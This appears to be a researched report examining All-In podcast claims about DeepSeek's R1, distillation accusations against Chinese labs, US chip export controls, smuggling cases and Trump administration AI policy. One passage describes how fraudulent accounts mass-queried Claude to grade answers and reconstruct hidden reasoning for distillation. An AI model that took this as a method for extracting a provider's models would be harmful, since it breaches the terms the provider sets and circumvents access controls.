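R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek didn't need o1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model without giving it worked examples. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. A program could check the answers by comparing them with known solutions or running tests on code. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, against 74.4% for the first version of o1. R1-Zero was weaker at competitive programming, with a rating of 1,444 to o1's 1,843. It also inherited whatever V3 had picked up from the web, so it doesn't rule out indirect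 help from older OpenAI models.

DeepSeek could have invented a good training method and also trained on OpenAI's outputs, so Kalanick's impression that the paper did not read like copied work doesn't settle the question.

Reviewers asked DeepSeek about this when *Nature* was considering the R1 paper. Scientific American reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek denied R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said its base model had been trained on AI-written text already on the web. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. This is stronger support than DeepSeek's denial alone, but it shows only that DeepSeek could have built R1 without those examples.

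### OpenAI's own training data

Calacanis called OpenAI's complaint "kind of rich" and said the company had itself been "caught red handed", citing the lawsuit in which the New York Times accuses it of copying articles without permission. Friedberg also mentioned the disputes over YouTube videos and Scarlett Johansson's voice. He called the Johansson dispute a lawsuit, but she had hired lawyers and not sued, and OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress. 404 Media pointed out the same irony in an article whose web address includes the words "deepseek might have stolen all the data openai stole from us".

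OpenAI argued in January 2024, in reply to the Times, that training on publicly available internet material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Courts had not settled this when Calacanis spoke, so "caught red handed" was premature. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on the training itself, although one of them held that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use.

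The Times's complaint rests on copyright law, while OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek rests mainly on the terms customers accept when they open an account. OpenAI could be right in both disputes or wrong in both. Calacanis's charge is a good reason not to feel sorry for OpenAI, but it has no bearing on what DeepSeek did.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI made more specific accusations on 12 February 2026, in a letter to the House Select Committee on China. It wrote that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters story in The News. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. If OpenAI is right, the employees collected its outputs deliberately rather than picking them up accidentally through web crawling.

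But a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) described the letter as a warning about the training of R1's successor. About R1, the story added mainly that OpenAI had begun raising concerns privately soon after the model came out. The think tank FDD, in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), also stressed conduct that continued over the following year.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, under 1%, to DeepSeek and said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers, and others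 asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, may therefore not fully protect the model.

Anthropic did not mention R1 or say when DeepSeek's campaign took place. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls, which it had long supported. If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek was willing to distil an American rival's models at some point, which makes it more plausible that DeepSeek had done so before R1. But the account is not evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs.

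On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. PBS News (2026) reported that the administration would work with American companies to identify it. His memo did not name any company, as Even Keel News (2026) noted, so it gives no direct evidence about R1. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memo as an escalation of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such copying and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

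By then some people in Washington were treating the claim about R1 as established. In written testimony for a House hearing that April, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack and that a DeepSeek paper described using external data to improve the model. But external data can be anything from outside the company, including web pages, and in its account of R1, DeepSeek names its own models as the source of the reasoning samples.

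In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA went further than Kratsios and accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others by name of distilling American models, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026). Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). By October Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026). The article also noted that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

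## Could export controls hold China back, and what did the episodes show about Trump's policy?

The controls probably slowed China by limiting its computing power, but Chinese companies still released models only months behind the best American ones. The episodes showed little about Trump's policy. Sacks described one executive order on AI and gave no opinion on chip controls, which the administration tightened in April 2025 and loosened in July.

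### What China could buy in January 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set limits on the computing speed of chips going to China and on the speed of their connections to other chips. A chip over both limits needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. A year later the department dropped the connection limit and relied on a score, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence, and densely built chips need one at lower scores.

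| Chip | Difference | Status in China, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Nvidia's standard AI chips; the H100 scores about 15,800 | Licence needed since August 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Slower connections between chips | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Scores about 2,400, but has faster memory than the H100 | Legal |

Sacks gave the correct dates for the H100 and H800. The H20 runs a finished model better than its score suggests, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading parameters from memory.

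### The Singapore back door

When Calacanis asked in the second episode whether the US should ban more chips, Palihapitiya said he didn't know. He then described an online claim that DeepSeek was getting Nvidia chips through shell companies in Singapore. He said Singapore accounted for up to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue, and people were speculating that all of those chips went on to China. He called this an "enormous claim" and checked whether the chips could be in Singapore. He had found about 100 data centres there, using 876 megawatts in total, which seemed to him far too little to run that many chips.

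The arithmetic supports him on that point. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in the year to January 2025, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that charts company data. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy about 790,000 H100s. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so the whole purchase would need roughly 1,000 megawatts before cooling. Some of the money paid for other products, but if it had all bought H100s, they would have taken up most of the country's data-centre capacity, which Singapore's government put at more than 1,400 megawatts in 2024.

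But the figure Palihapitiya used records where Nvidia sends the bill, not where the chips go. A multinational can order through its Singapore office and have the servers delivered to another country. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), issued the day after the episode, quoted a filing in which Nvidia called shipments to Singapore "insignificant". Heijmans (2025) reported a minister's statement that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024, when customers there accounted for 22% of it. One per cent of that quarter's $35.1 billion is about 12,000 chips, which need around 15 megawatts. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) said the chips delivered there served the government, large companies and cloud providers. Nvidia has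 since begun reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as edgar.tools' *Segment Information* shows, though this doesn't reveal where the chips end up either.

So the revenue figure is not evidence that a quarter of Nvidia's chips went to China, but it doesn't rule out smuggling on a smaller scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia billed to Singapore and about a quarter of the $17.1 billion it billed to customers in China that year.

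A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. The official gave no public evidence. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

### The smuggling cases

The first large case came within a month of the episode, in February 2025, when Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use about $390 million worth of servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The H200 is a later Hopper chip with more memory. In November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Singapore charged another executive over the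 purchase of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

Meanwhile, Malaysia was investigating a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that the US put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November. Megaspeed says it complies with the export controls.

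Nvidia had long denied that anyone was diverting its best chips to China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the diversion "somewhere down the road, from our customers’ customers’ customer". He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, although Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors see all its boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

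Huang had good commercial reasons to keep denying the smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens. But he didn't say how many chips were involved, and nothing in these reports links the smuggling to DeepSeek's work on R1. Palihapitiya's most cautious remark, that he didn't think anybody knew where the chips ended up, still looks right for January 2025.

China can also use American chips without importing them. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Palihapitiya's test would miss this, because a chip that really is in a Singapore data centre can still be used to train a Chinese model.

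### Would the controls make China stronger?

Friedberg doubted that even a ban without loopholes would work for long. He compared the chip controls with sanctions on Russia and said on All-In that buyers who lose one supplier create another. He expected China to build its own chip factories and eventually copy the machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest circuits. He said that if anyone could do it, it was "probably the modern Chinese".

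Palihapitiya thought it was "worse than that". He said AI models could now help design chips that don't need ASML's best machines, and he pointed to Groq, a company he had backed, whose chip uses an old 14-nanometre process. Groq's chip runs models quickly, but each one holds only about 230 megabytes of data in its own fast memory, so holding the full R1 would take some 2,900 of them. Groq also designed the chip for running models, not training them. A country with plenty of factories and electricity could realistically use simple chips, but they wouldn't end the shortage.

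His broader argument was that constraints push people to invent. DeepSeek's workaround for the H800's slow connections is a good example. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published two days before the episode, contains the best reply. He argued that when training gets more efficient, companies spend as much or more to get a better model, because a more capable model is worth so much. Suppose DeepSeek finds a way to get three times as much from each chip and publishes it. An American company with ten times as many chips can adopt the method and still have ten times the effective computing power.

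Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips but hardly millions, so controls could decide whether China had such systems at the same time as the US. Amodei has a commercial interest in this policy, but he was right about the scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, more than Palihapitiya's figure for all of Singapore.

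DeepSeek's own statements also support Amodei. The chip shortage may have made its engineers more inventive, but it also held back their models. Liang told an interviewer that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train R1's successor on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and had gone back to Nvidia's. That December, DeepSeek wrote in its report on V3.2, a later model, that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

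Friedberg's prediction will take longer to judge. Huawei's output is growing, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that its chips would supply only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because he expects Nvidia's output to grow faster. McGuire supports export controls, and his forecasts depend on how many working chips Chinese factories can make, which outsiders can only estimate. Many of Huawei's earlier chips also contained parts that Taiwan's TSMC had made for an intermediary, so they are a poor guide to what China's own factories can produce.

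Friedberg may still be right about China copying ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the company's most advanced type of machine. The prototype could generate the right light but had not produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. That would be late if Amodei's timetable is roughly correct, but not if the race lasts decades.

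It is harder to tell how much of this the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and has pursued self-sufficiency ever since. When the US let Nvidia resume H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips. This weakens Friedberg's argument considerably, because Beijing was trying to replace American chips even when it could have had them. The controls still helped Huawei by guaranteeing it customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

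### Was China three to six months behind?

Sacks based his estimate of three to six months on the gap of about four months between o1 and R1.

Four months is correct if counted from the preview of o1 in September 2024 to R1, but the gap is only about six weeks if counted from the full version of o1, released on 5 December. Sacks himself said OpenAI had been training o1 internally many months before, and counting from then makes the gap longer than he estimated. Comparing release dates also measures the gap when it is smallest. It widens again when the leader releases a better model, and OpenAI had already announced o3.

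Later measurements found a larger typical gap. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI-testing body, compared DeepSeek's newest model with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on nearly all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from four to fourteen months. R1's four months would be at the bottom of that range. The average was closer to the older estimate of six to twelve months, which Sacks had thought people would abandon. By June 2026 his own estimate was six to nine months.

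Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the controls, so a lag of seven months doesn't show that they failed. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation would all have shortened the lag.

### What Sacks said about policy

In the All-In episode recorded on 23 January and published two days later, Sacks said that Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which he called a "100 page monstrosity of burdensome regulation". He said the new order, which Trump had signed that day, committed the US to global dominance in AI and called for an AI Action Plan. Sacks said he would write the plan with Michael Kratsios and the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and that they would work out what the industry needed to make America first. He also said the administration wanted AI models to be politically unbiased.

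The main requirement in Biden's order was that developers of very large models report their training runs and share safety-test results with the government. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of that, so an American company training a similar model would not have had to report it.

In the second episode Sacks said he would not "take sides" between open and closed models. He mentioned that DeepSeek might have obtained chips illegally and that American companies would take countermeasures against distillation, but he proposed no government action on either. Neither his talk of "dominance" nor his dislike of regulation shows whether he favored tighter or looser chip controls, and he was still waiting for ethics clearance to work on policy. Palihapitiya said that Sacks and Trump would make a good decision about chips, but he was expressing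 his own confidence in a friend.

### What the administration did

The administration's first large move on chips was a restriction: on 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). In May the administration scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including Singapore. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

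Sacks publicly defended the H20 decision. He argued that refusing to sell would give Huawei the whole Chinese market and help it grow into a global competitor. Friedberg had made a similar argument on the podcast after Sacks left.

The Action Plan appeared on 23 July, and Trump presented it at the event that All-In co-hosted. It called for government support for open models, a position Sacks had avoided taking in January. On chips, it recommended stronger enforcement and features for checking a chip's location, only nine days after Nvidia's H20 announcement. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to sell China weaker chips and keep the best ones from it.

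That became harder to argue in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) reported that Huang met Trump and Republican senators on 3 December, amid heavy lobbying over sales to China. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, which the US had barred in 2022, and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. On the same day the Justice Department announced the Houston smuggling case, which also involved the H200. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 allowed sales case by case, with limits on volume.

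### Controls on models

Palihapitiya, speaking as a private citizen, had opposed identity checks for users of AI models, arguing that nobody checks the identity of cloud customers. But in January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, under an order Trump signed at the end of his first term. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring developers to provide government identification to use some of its most advanced models.

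The administration went further in 2026 and began to intervene in the release of American AI models, which nothing on the podcast had suggested. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described an executive order of June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this licensing in practice, which seems fair because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for weeks will probably not treat the framework as optional.

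Biden had mostly asked for information in his order. Sacks had called that burdensome, and 17 months later the government he had joined was holding back finished models. The models had become much more capable in between, which may explain the change better than any shift in principle. The administration had also supported open models, but by July 2026 Huang was back in Washington trying to calm officials' worries about them after the Chinese company Moonshot released its powerful Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

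The policy was still unsettled in December 2026. The government was keeping details of its model testing secret, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that the government had opened talks with China on AI, and that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Congress was considering two bipartisan bills that would add controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, The Korea Times reported. During Huang's testimony, Trump posted that the investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News.
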